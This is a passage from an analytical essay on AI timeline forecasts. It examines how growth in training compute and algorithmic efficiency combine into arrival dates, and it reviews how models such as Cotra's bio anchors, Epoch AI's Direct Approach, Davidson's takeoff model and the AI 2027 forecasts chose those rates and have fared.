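The formula also roughly explains a large revision to an older forecast. *Takeoff speeds update* raised the growth of effective compute in Tom Davidson's model of AI progress from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, which is 2.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. The original date for full automation of the economy was 2040, or 18 years after 2022, the base year for the model's algorithms. Dividing 18 by 2.7 gives about 6.7 years, which puts the date in late 2028. The update's own date was about 2030, though it also made one other change.

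Compounding is easy to underestimate, even in careful work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that progress at the upper bound of current estimates could cut the compute needed for a given capability 10- to 100-fold by 2030. But the report's upper bound is 6-fold a year, which would cut the requirement about 1,300-fold in four years. A 10- to 100-fold cut over four years corresponds to 1.8- to 3.2-fold a year, near the bottom of the report's range.

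### Why the late tail is longer

T has the growth rate in its denominator, so lowering the rate delays the date by more than raising it by the same amount advances it. In the first row of the table, h + a is 1.08. If the true value is 0.4 higher, the threshold arrives after 4.1 years, 1.5 years earlier than forecast. If it is 0.4 lower, the threshold arrives after 8.8 years, 3.3 years later.

More generally, let T₀ be the central estimate of the arrival time, and suppose the rate could be a fraction x higher or lower. The arrival time is then T₀/(1 + x) or T₀/(1 − x), so the delay in the slow case is (1 + x)/(1 − x) times the time saved in the fast one. The delay is 3 times as large if x is 0.5 and 9 times as large if x is 0.8. As the rate approaches zero, the arrival time grows without limit.

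Forecasters should report medians rather than means, because a small chance that progress almost stops can move the mean by decades, or make it infinite, while barely affecting the median. Percentiles are also easy to calculate without a simulation when G is known. The 90th percentile of T is G divided by the 10th percentile of the rate.

Some estimates of the efficiency rate itself have the same asymmetry. Whitfill and colleagues also calculate their estimate by dividing by an uncertain number, and the upper end of their 95% interval is roughly four times as far from the central estimate as the lower end on a logarithmic scale.

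Published forecasts have much longer late tails than this division alone would produce. Epoch AI's 2023 model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a 50% chance by 2029 and a 90% chance by 2084. A major reason is that the model limits growth in both spending and efficiency. It caps the cost of a training run at a share of world output, equal to about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023 (80% interval). Efficiency gains level off at a median of about five orders of magnitude.

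When a simulated future approaches both limits before meeting the requirement, h + a shrinks to what cheaper computing and a growing world economy can provide, and closing the rest of the gap can take decades. Nobody has observed either limit, so the 2084 date depends heavily on Epoch AI's judgment about them.

The *Monte Carlo analysis* page for Davidson's model gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2029, a median of 2043, an 80% chance by 2071 and a 10% chance that AGI comes in 2100 or later. The mean is 2051, eight years after the median.

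Some forecasters lengthen the tail further to allow for mistakes in the model. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts when AI could replace an AI project's entire coding staff. Eli Lifland, one of its creators, moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, partly because an earlier version had proved too optimistic.

### Adding the two uncertainties

The uncertainty in the total growth rate comes from a standard formula:

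Var(h + a) = Var(h) + Var(a) + 2 Cov(h, a)

The covariance is zero if h and a are independent. It is positive if high values of one tend to go with high values of the other.

Take an 80% range of 2- to 5-fold a year for training compute, which is only illustrative, and Anson Ho's 2- to 50-fold for efficiency, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In orders of magnitude, h is 0.50 ± 0.20 and a is 1.00 ± 0.70. If both have normal distributions and are independent, their half-ranges combine like the short sides of a right triangle:

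√(0.20² + 0.70²) ≈ 0.73

The total rate is therefore 1.50 ± 0.73. The efficiency range is 3.5 times as wide as the hardware range, and variance scales with the square of the width, so efficiency accounts for about 92% of the variance.

With G still at 6, the percentiles of the arrival time in years are:

| What is uncertain | 10th | Median | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
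| Efficiency only | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Both, independent | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| Both, correlation 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| Both, correlation 1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

If the two rates are independent, a perfect forecast of training compute would move the 90th-percentile date earlier by only about three months, compared with more than three years for a perfect forecast of algorithmic efficiency.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the uncertainties in the separate growth factors as compounding into uncertainty about the overall rate. The combined range is wider than either range alone, but narrower than the ±0.90 that comes from adding the two half-ranges, because independent errors partly cancel. A forecaster who multiplies the two low growth factors for a pessimistic case and the two high ones for an optimistic case is in effect assuming that the two errors are perfectly correlated.

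The 92% share also depends on Ho's range, which is a personal judgment. If efficiency had the same 2- to 5-fold range as training compute, each would supply half the variance, and the arrival time would be 4.7 to 8.3 years with a median of 6.0. With the 2- to 6-fold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, efficiency would supply 59% of the variance. The wider range supplies most of the variance, and a larger share than the widths alone suggest. Efficiency will probably keep the wider range for some time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that efficiency is especially hard to forecast when companies keep their new techniques secret.

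### When the rates move together

Future hardware growth and efficiency growth are probably positively correlated, because efficiency gains depend partly on hardware. Funding also affects both, since a company that loses it will buy fewer chips and hire fewer researchers.

In the extreme case, efficiency growth is exactly proportional to hardware growth, so a = kh. The total rate is then (1 + k)h, and hardware's contribution to the variance is (1 + k)² times as large as it would be if the two were independent. If efficiency grows 3-fold when compute grows 4-fold, k is 0.79. With training compute growing between 2- and 5-fold a year, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude then takes between 4.8 and 11.1 years to close. With efficiency growth fixed at 3-fold, it takes between 5.1 and 7.7 years, so the dependence widens the range mainly by delaying the slow case.

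It also makes the variance shares less meaningful, because the covariance term can't be assigned to either driver alone. Hardware looks unimportant when the two drivers are treated as independent, but if efficiency partly depends on hardware, a forecaster who learns the growth rate of chips also learns something about efficiency. Epoch AI's 2023 model samples spending growth and efficiency growth separately, so it omits this link, and its interval is too narrow in this respect.

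Measurement errors create a correlation in the opposite direction. Whitfill and colleagues estimate past efficiency growth by inferring the growth of effective compute from the time horizon and subtracting the growth of training compute. If they overestimated training compute growth by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, they would underestimate efficiency growth by the same amount, and the sum would still be right. When both of a forecaster's rates come from this kind of calculation, treating their errors as independent overstates the uncertainty about the past total. The cancellation doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether either rate will change.

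### How large is the gap?

So far G has been exactly 6, but nobody knows the requirement for an important threshold that precisely. For moderate uncertainties that are independent of each other, the relative variances approximately add:

(σ_T/T)² ≈ (σ_G/G)² + (σ_r/r)²

Here r is h + a, and σ is the standard deviation of each quantity. The gap adds more uncertainty to the forecast date than the two growth rates combined when its percentage uncertainty is larger than that of their sum. With the wide ranges above, the sum is uncertain by 0.73/1.50, or 48%, so a gap of 6 orders of magnitude would have to be uncertain by at least 2.9 orders of magnitude in each direction to contribute more than the rates.

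A smaller error in the threshold would outweigh the uncertainty in the two rates if the efficiency range were narrower or the threshold were closer. If the efficiency range were only 2- to 6-fold, the total rate would be uncertain by 30%, and a threshold error of 1.8 orders of magnitude would be enough. When G is 2, an error of one order of magnitude is enough even with Ho's wide range.

Estimates of real gaps can easily be this uncertain. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives a best guess of 4 orders of magnitude between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them. In Kwa's model, the gap between January 2026 and 99% automation of AI research could be anywhere from 3 to 10 orders of magnitude at the extremes of his ranges. He considers the two key uncertainties in AI timelines to be how effective compute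 relates to automation and how to measure algorithmic progress.

Time horizons leave at least as much room for disagreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, another creator of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, asks whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability is enough to automate coding, or whether the horizon must be 100 years, which is 1,200 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises the horizon about 2.8-fold, so getting from one month to 100 years would take 6.8 orders of magnitude more effective compute. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would take six years to grow that much.

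This calculation assumes that each doubling of the horizon is equally hard. If later doublings are easier, the gap is smaller. Kwa points out that changing only the parameter for how difficulty varies between doublings can move the AI Futures model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that parameter well, which is one reason his own model doesn't use it.

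A seemingly modest change to a threshold can also change G greatly. In Epoch AI's 2023 model, the requirement depends on how much text a human judge must read to tell an AI's scientific writing from a scientist's. When Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* raised that amount from roughly one scientific paper to ten, the median date moved from 2033 to 2057.

The effect is so large because error falls slowly with scale. The amount of text a judge needs to tell a model's writing from a person's is roughly inversely proportional to the difference between them, so a model needs a tenth of the excess error to go undetected over ten times as much text. Under the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues that Epoch AI uses, cutting both error terms to a tenth takes a model about 900 times as large and about 3,700 times as much training text. That requires around 3 million times as much compute,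 or 6.5 orders of magnitude, before Epoch AI's later adjustments to the requirement.

Convergence Analysis also varied G, which is how much slower human judges are assumed to be than a statistically ideal judge. If people are nearly as good as the ideal judge, the AI has to write much more convincingly, and the median moved to 2076. Assuming slower judges moved the median no earlier than 2025, because the model excludes the possibility that training runs of up to 10²⁵ FLOP were enough. Uncertainty about G therefore adds mostly to the late tail in this model.

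An error in G shifts the forecast date more when effective compute grows slowly. In another version of Epoch AI's code, Convergence Analysis replaced the original scaling law with a corrected one. The median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. A shift of ten years for two orders of magnitude implies that effective compute in this version grows only about 1.6-fold a year by the 2040s. At the 12-fold annual growth in the first row of the illustration, the same correction would move the date by less than two years.

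### Extending a capability trend

Many forecasters extend a measured trend in capability instead of estimating h, a and G separately. The wide range for efficiency therefore doesn't necessarily make a forecast almost useless.

Going from a 16-hour time horizon to a one-month horizon, about 170 working hours, takes 3.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes two years. At four months per doubling, the pace that Kokotajlo cites for the period since developers scaled up reinforcement learning, it takes a little over one year. Neither calculation uses an efficiency rate.

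To see why, suppose capability rises by k points for every order of magnitude of effective compute. The observed trend is then k(h + a) points a year. If the threshold is D points away, the gap is G = D/k, and:

T = (D/k) / (h + a) = D / (k(h + a))

The forecaster can observe the whole denominator as the slope of the trend, so the date does not depend on whether most of the growth came from hardware or from efficiency. A higher estimate of a with the same k would contradict the observed trend. If k changes to fit the trend, the gap grows proportionally and the date stays the same. The variance calculation above treated a and G as unrelated, so it overstates the uncertainty of a forecast that takes both from the same trend.

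The split starts to matter when one of the rates changes. Suppose a threshold is 5.6 years away on the current trend, and hardware growth then falls from 4-fold to 2-fold a year:

| Efficiency growth before the slowdown | Capability growth afterwards | Years to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year, unaffected | 72% of trend | 7.7 |
| 10× a year, unaffected | 81% of trend | 6.8 |
| Any rate, proportional to hardware | 50% of trend | 11.1 |

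The first percentage is (log 2 + log 3)/(log 4 + log 3), and the second has log 10 in place of log 3. When efficiency improves faster, a slowdown in hardware growth reduces the overall rate by a smaller percentage, because hardware accounted for less of the trend.

If efficiency growth does not depend on hardware, capability grows at 67% to 87% of trend across Ho's whole range of 2- to 50-fold efficiency growth. If it depends fully on hardware, capability grows at 50% of trend, whatever the efficiency rate was. For partial dependence, it is reasonable to assume that a slowdown of this size reduces efficiency growth from 3-fold to between 2- and 2.5-fold. Capability then grows at 56% to 65% of trend, and the threshold is 8.6 to 10 years away. So for predicting the effect of a chip shortage, knowing how strongly efficiency depends on hardware is more useful than measuring past efficiency growth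 precisely.

Whitfill and colleagues don't need the efficiency rate for their forecast because they assume that efficiency grows in full proportion to compute. If efficiency is partly independent of compute, their method overestimates the delay.

### Common errors

A common mistake is to count scale-dependent gains twice. A gap measured with today's methods already includes the benefit of running them at larger scale, so that benefit shouldn't be counted again in *a*.

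In an extreme case, new ideas improve efficiency only 1.3-fold a year, and the rest of the measured 3-fold rate comes from using existing methods in bigger training runs. If compute grows 4-fold a year, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude then takes 8.4 years to close, compared with 5.6 years when the gains from bigger runs are double-counted. The true error is probably smaller, because better training data and new scale-dependent methods would raise the 1.3-fold rate.

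Using catch-up rates at the frontier makes forecasts too early. In the illustration, the threshold arrives in 3.3 years at MIRI's median rate of 16-fold a year and in 2.5 years at the 60-fold rate. The 6-fold estimate from Ho and colleagues, which is closer to a frontier rate, gives 4.3 years. A commenter on the full version of MIRI's post thought its rates were too high even for catch-up progress but considered 3-fold too low.

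Calibrating the gap with one efficiency rate and projecting with another can make the forecast date too early or too late. If a threshold is 5.6 years away on the observed trend, the gap is 6 orders of magnitude at 3-fold efficiency growth and 8.9 at 10-fold. Combining the smaller gap with the faster rate gives 3.7 years, and combining the larger gap with the slower rate gives 8.3. This mistake is easy to make because the requirement and the growth rate often come from different papers.

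Finally, forecasters often assume that the rates will stay constant. When they change, the gap has to equal the total growth over all the years:

G = (h₁ + a₁) + (h₂ + a₂) + … + (h_T + a_T)

Suppose training compute grows 4-fold a year for three years and 2-fold a year after that, while algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year throughout. Effective compute then grows by 3.2 orders of magnitude in the first three years. Compared with a forecast that assumes 4-fold growth in training compute throughout, a threshold 3 orders of magnitude away is reached on time, one 6 orders away is reached a year late, and one 12 orders away is reached about three years late. A forecast that used the slower rate from the start would put the first threshold about a year too late.

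Changes in the rates can also make a forecast date earlier. In Kwa's model, compute grows more slowly after 2029, but AI systems take over more of the research, and efficiency rises by three to eight orders of magnitude by 2035. If efficiency instead grew at a constant rate of 5-fold a year from January 2026, it would rise by about six orders of magnitude.

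## How have published forecasts treated the two drivers, and how have they fared?

Since 2020, forecasters have built several detailed models of how much effective compute a capability threshold requires and when developers will have it. Their central dates run from 2027 to about 2050. AI has not clearly reached any of the thresholds, so it is too early to grade the dates, but there are now several years of data on the growth rates behind them.

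### Starting from the brain

Ajeya Cotra wrote the most influential of these models in 2020 for Open Philanthropy. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that AI would count as transformative if it made the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Cotra had no long benchmark trend to extend, so she used biology to estimate how much compute would be required. Most of her estimates started from the compute needed to train a neural network about as large as the human brain. These estimates were higher if the network had to learn from tasks lasting hours or years rather than seconds. Her highest estimate counted all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She then took a weighted average of the estimates.

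*Transformative AI and Compute* lists the growth assumptions behind a forecast that put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. The forecast assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after growing by six orders of magnitude. Spending on one training run would rise from about $1 million to at most 1% of the largest economy's annual output. Algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, with a total gain of one to five orders of magnitude. The forecast also assumed that none of these trends would affect the others.

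Cotra took her efficiency rate mainly from a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, who found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this to about 1.3-fold because researchers could optimise directly for an image benchmark but could not yet test methods on transformative AI. She said she had spent less time on efficiency than on any other main part of the model.

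A 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, blames this rate for most of the model's error. It uses figures that John Crox compiled for *Takeoff speeds update*, in which physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, for a total of 10.7-fold. (The retrospective also gives 3.6-fold as the total growth Cotra had expected. That looks like a slip, since Crox puts the expected total for a similar model at about 2.5-fold.)

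The arrival formula gives a rough check. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap in 2020 at twelve orders of magnitude. If the expected total was 2.5-fold and efficiency supplied 1.3-fold, physical compute supplied about 1.9-fold:

| Physical compute | Efficiency | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× a year | 1.3× a year | 30 | 2050 |
| 1.9× | 3× | 16 | 2036 |
| 3.6× | 1.3× | 18 | 2038 |
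| 3.6× | 3× | 12 | 2032 |

Of the two growth-rate errors, the one for efficiency was slightly larger. Correcting either error alone would have brought the forecast date forward by more than a decade.

Cotra herself first changed her forecast in 2022, mainly for a different reason, a lower requirement for transformative AI. She now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most AI research, because the faster research would soon produce systems that could do everything else. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

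She had also set FLOP per dollar in 2020 nearly 10 times too low. That error equals about eight years of hardware progress at her assumed rate, but correcting it moves the forecast date by only two and a half years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Her reasons for updating in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* include more investment in research, but not a correction to the historical efficiency rate. A commenter pointed out that newer data suggested efficiency was doubling every year.

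Cotra's 2050 date could still be right under her original definition, which requires the world economy to grow 20 to 30% a year. That is much harder to reach than the automation of AI research. Critics who call the date twenty years too late are usually judging it by a different milestone.

### Two models from 2023

For its 2023 model, the Direct Approach, Epoch AI estimated the training compute needed for transformative AI from a scaling law and a hypothetical test with human judges. For hardware, it started from a largest training run costing $61 million in 2023 and assumed that spending would grow 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year (80% interval) until it neared a cap, while computing got cheaper. For algorithmic efficiency, it started from the rate of improvement in computer vision, about 2.5-fold a year, and adjusted for how different transformative AI might be. The median date for transformative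 AI was 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030.

An earlier version of the model projected that spending would grow by only 34 to 91% a year. In October 2023 Epoch AI switched from the trend for the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones, which raised the central estimate from about 1.6-fold to about 3-fold a year. Crox later put the actual growth at about 2.5-fold, so the hardware error was serious in the first version but small in the second. The requirement is now the weakest part of the model, since changing how much text a judge reads can move the median by more than two decades. Nobody knows yet whether Epoch AI set the requirement too high or too low.

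Tom Davidson's model, also from 2023, kept Cotra's method for estimating how much training compute advanced AI would need, but let the two drivers affect each other. As AI automates more tasks, it attracts more investment and does more of the research on chips and algorithms, so hardware and efficiency accelerate together. Davidson expected AI to go from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them in about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

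Crox changed the growth rates and the requirement separately, which shows how much each contributed to the original date:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Observed growth in compute and efficiency | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement moved the date by eight years, while the faster growth moved it by five or six. Epoch AI's growth rates alone gave late 2034, so they don't fully explain Crox's date of 2030, which Astral Codex Ten attributes to the use of Epoch AI's numbers.

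The new requirement depends on Crox's guess that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's model has a gap of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation, so starting from 2.5% gives a requirement of about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, compared with 10³⁶ originally. Crox thinks anything from 1 to 10% is plausible and admits that the figure is hard to ground in data. Davidson's original requirement was probably the largest error in his model, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that his growth rates were too low.

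Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) also bases its requirement on the brain, divides research into tasks that AI gradually automates, and assumes new ideas get harder to find as efficiency improves. With its median settings, it predicts AGI in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. No retrospective appears to have tested its assumptions separately, so its largest source of error is unknown.

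### AI 2027's forecast of chips

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, supplied the hardware numbers. He expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year:

1.35 (chip efficiency) × 1.65 (chip production) ≈ 2.25

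Dean got the 1.35 figure by extending a historical trend in performance per unit of chip area. He measured performance by area rather than per chip so that a bigger chip wouldn't count as better engineering. For production, he expected capacity for packaging and high-bandwidth memory to double every year, then divided that factor of two by 1.2 because the newer processes are harder.

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Estimate from Epoch AI's data |
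|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | About 7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 53 million if sales grow 2.5-fold |
| 2027 | 100 million | 134 million if sales grow 2.5-fold again |

The 2025 forecast was only 10% too low, but two errors partly cancelled. Dean started from a higher stock than Epoch AI now estimates and expected it to roughly double during 2025, when it tripled. The jump in performance from Blackwell chips explains part of the unexpected growth. His packaging assumption has held up fairly well, since TSMC's later figure of more than 80% growth a year lies between his rates before and after the adjustment.

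The stock would now reach 100 million even if sales grew only about 1.5-fold in 2027, after growing 2.5-fold in 2026. Dean's electricity forecast was less accurate. He expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 27 gigawatts for all the chips sold by then.

Dean also expected the leading company's share of the compute stock to grow 1.5-fold a year, so that its own compute would grow 3.4-fold. He used OpenAI as the example, with 460,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024. At that rate it would have had about 1.6 million a year later, and Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.74 million. Dean expected a wafer shortage after 2027 to slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With chips still improving 1.35-fold a year, new computing power would then grow about 1.7-fold a year.

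### How one forecaster chose both rates

Eli Lifland, who worked on the timelines for *AI 2027*, gathered evidence on both drivers in May 2025 to update his forecast. For efficiency, he compared models with similar scores. DeepSeek-V3, for example, came out 21 months after GPT-4 and beat it on several benchmarks with about a sixth of the training compute, which implies a gain of at least 2.8-fold a year. Comparisons on general tests mostly gave gains of 2.5- to 3.5-fold, and those on mathematics and coding gave more than 10-fold. He also compared generations of Alibaba's Qwen models at similar compute, which gave about 4-fold.

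Lifland settled on roughly 4-fold, with most weight on general ability. He then increased the rate by a third on a logarithmic scale, because such comparisons could miss innovations that help more at larger scale:

4^(4/3) ≈ 6.3

Two other researchers he consulted had suggested about 4.5-fold.

His estimate of 6.3 is close to the 6-fold figure that Ho and colleagues later estimated at the frontier, but the adjustment for scale may count scale-dependent gains twice.

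Lifland estimated that training compute had recently grown 4.5-fold a year and expected that rate to continue through 2027, then fall to 1.55-fold a year by 2031 as investment reached its limits. He also expected growth in the number of researchers to fall from 50% to 10% a year, which would slow the human contribution to efficiency. Outsiders can't yet check the 4.5-fold rate for 2026. The slowdown he forecast is plausible, although 1.55-fold is below the 1.8- to 2.5-fold annual growth that seems likely for the world's stock of compute through 2030.

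### Why the *AI 2027* group changed its dates

The original timelines model for *AI 2027* used METR's time horizon to set the requirement for a superhuman coder, an AI that could match a company with 30 copies of each programmer, all as good as the company's best programmer and working 30 times as fast. With median settings, the simpler version of the model predicted this coder would arrive in January 2027 if each doubling of the horizon took less effective compute than the last, and in September 2028 if each took the same amount.

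In December 2025 the group replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which put the same milestone in December 2031. The group attributes the five-year delay relative to January 2027 to these changes:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | About 2 years |
| Compute and research staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | About 1 year |
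| Other settings, mostly about the time horizon | About 1 year |

The first change corrected two mistakes. The old model ignored that efficiency gains get harder to find, so doubling research speed doubled the growth of efficiency indefinitely. It also overestimated how much AI systems would speed up research before the milestone, partly because of a bug.

The third change made efficiency depend on hardware. In the old model, faster coding directly sped up research, while in the new one researchers can run short of compute for experiments. So about three of the five years came from changing how the model represents research, rather than from new measurements of either driver.

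The new dates are still sensitive to assumptions about the horizon. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the model's date for an automated coder was 2029. An automated coder is a slightly easier milestone than a superhuman coder, because it only has to replace a company's coding staff. If every doubling of the horizon is equally hard, the date becomes 2034. If the horizon also doubles every four months, as it seems to have done recently, the date becomes 2030.

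The group's August 2026 update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), tries to make the requirement less dependent on time horizons. Its preferred measure is coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and 20 for an automated coder:

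5 months × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives a date around May 2028. However, METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, in a study it considered biased downward. Starting from 1.04, the same formula gives spring 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which moves the date to late 2027 if the uplift is now 2.

The other new measure is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown 10-fold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Time horizons, uplift and revenue gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves only modest weight because he had to guess what value of each measure would correspond to an automated coder, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen values that fit their existing views.

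All three measures are also ways of setting the requirement. They go into the same model with the same projections of compute and research staff, so an error in those projections would affect every version. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster in the group, notes that it hasn't updated the projections since December 2025 and that he now expects more spending on AI than he did then.

The update estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group now thinks progress fell short partly because AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed. Its forecasts now apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by regulation wouldn't count against them.

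### Forecasts that never separate the drivers

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated the time horizon at a doubling time of 170 days. On that trend, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability about four years later, in mid-2029. If the horizon doubles every four months instead, reaching that point would take less than three years. The largest error so far is therefore in the slope of the trend, and the trend alone doesn't show whether chips or algorithms caused that error.

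Revenue can serve the same purpose. The AI Futures group calculated in December 2025 that the annual revenue of frontier AI companies would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 if it kept growing 4.1-fold a year from about $20 billion. That is roughly the size of the world economy, so growth would have to slow unless AI had transformed the economy by then.

These forecasts need an extra assumption to allow for a chip shortage. Redwood Research expected compute growth to start slowing near the end of its four-year forecast period, so it had little confidence in the extrapolation. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of a one-month horizon in 2033 explicitly includes such a slowdown.

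### Which choices moved the dates most?

| Forecast | Training compute | Efficiency | Source of requirement | Do the drivers interact? | Central date | Largest error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Cheaper chips and rising spending, about 1.9× a year in total | 1.3× a year, with a cap | Brain | No | About 2050, transformative AI | Efficiency, closely followed by hardware |
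| Direct Approach (2023) | Spending up 2.5–3.5× a year, plus cheaper chips | 2.5× a year before adjustment | Scaling law and human judges | No | 2029, transformative AI | Hardware in the first version; unclear since |
| Davidson (2023) | About 1.9× a year at first | 1.3× a year at first | Brain | Yes | 2040, full automation | Probably the requirement |
| GATE (2025) | Changes with automation | Changes with automation | Brain | Yes | 2034, AGI | Unknown |
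| *AI 2027* (2025) | Leader's total compute up 3.4× a year | Research labour only | Time horizon | AI speeds up research, but experiments need no compute | 2027–2028, superhuman coder | Efficiency, through research automation |
| AI Futures Model (2025) | Growth slows over time | Labour and experimental compute | Time horizon; uplift and revenue added in 2026 | Yes | December 2031, superhuman coder | Too early to tell |
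| Redwood Research (2025) | Not separate | Not separate | Time horizon | Not modelled | Mid-2029, month-long tasks | Slope of the trend |

The dates in the table refer to different milestones, so comparing them exaggerates the disagreement. Changes within a single model are more informative. Lowering the requirement moved Davidson's date by eight years, and assuming that later horizon doublings are no easier moved Kokotajlo's by five. Errors in the growth rates mattered at least as much in Cotra's model, where the rates were far too low and the gap was very large.

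Letting the two drivers interact can make the forecast date earlier or later. In Davidson's model, AI improved both chips and algorithms, which sped up progress. In the AI Futures Model, limited compute for experiments delayed the superhuman coder by about a year. A forecaster who includes only the speedup from AI will tend to predict dates that are too early.

### Is compute the right thing to forecast?

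Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that compute scaling is the key to AI progress, and that better algorithms and data matter mainly because they let developers scale further. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra's approach replaces a vague question about AI progress with one about compute, which people can measure in FLOP.

The AI Futures group thinks that predicting AGI from the brain's computing power has a surprisingly good record. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used this method around 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s, long before most people took such dates seriously. But the group also credits Hans Moravec, who by the group's own account predicted 2010 and later changed his estimate to 2040. Counting his revised prediction while excusing the original makes the record look better.

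Astral Codex Ten defends Cotra's method on the grounds that progress has been smooth and that correcting one or two inputs gives roughly the dates now expected for AGI. This shows that the model was sensible, but it isn't an independent test, because AGI hasn't arrived and today's expectations come partly from similar models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the method from the start. He didn't think anyone could use the brain's computing power to estimate how much an AI would need, and he expected a new approach to AI to make such calculations irrelevant. He argued that if existing AI methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner.

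*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* responds to his first point that multiplying rough guesses works when each is only slightly wrong. If five factors are each off by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But one guess that is wrong by many orders of magnitude ruins the answer, and averaging it with other bad guesses doesn't help. For example, nematodes, a group of simple worms, accounted for more than 90% of Cotra's estimate of computation over evolution. Astral Codex Ten replies that the extreme estimates cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days, would barely change the forecast date.

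That reply supports the date better than the reasoning behind it. For example, Cotra raised her estimate of the compute required in response to the Chinchilla rule, even though the rule gave developers a way to get a better model from the same compute, which should bring AGI closer. She had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain, and under the rule a model of that size needed more training text.

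The critics also argue that reasoning models changed the relationship between compute and capability, because GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 without the usual 100-fold increase in training compute. Astral Codex Ten considers the change too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude, which is reasonable for a forecast made in 2020. If the early gain from reasoning models was about 10-fold, as Anson Ho estimates, it would close a twelfth of Cotra's gap, but half of a gap of two orders of magnitude.

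A deeper objection is that effective compute may not always have a definite value. A modern chess program needs about 50 times less computing power than the 1995 computer chess champion to play equally well, but more computing power could not practically bring the old program up to modern strength. If today's methods can't reach a threshold at any realistic scale, the requirement in today's FLOP is either astronomical or meaningless. Forecasters who use benchmarks instead of the brain also have this problem, though it is less severe when the threshold is close.

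Other critics accept the method but object to how Cotra used it. The blogger Nostalgebraist warned that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses, citing her efficiency rate as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety evaluator, thought she was overconfident because she gave important rates single values instead of ranges. Her model gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the current median forecast date.

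Later models use ranges, but this helps only if the errors are as independent as the simulation assumes. Cotra's estimates of the efficiency rate, the growth of physical compute and the starting value for FLOP per dollar were all too low. A model that sampled each independently would have given that combination a very low probability.

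## Which indicators would narrow each uncertainty?

Chip sales, building permits and training experiments can reveal errors in forecast growth rates years before AGI arrives. The usefulness of each indicator depends on what it measures, how often new figures appear, how much advance notice it gives and which readings would change a forecast. Even an accurate indicator isn't worth following if no plausible reading would change the forecast.

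### From equipment orders to running chips

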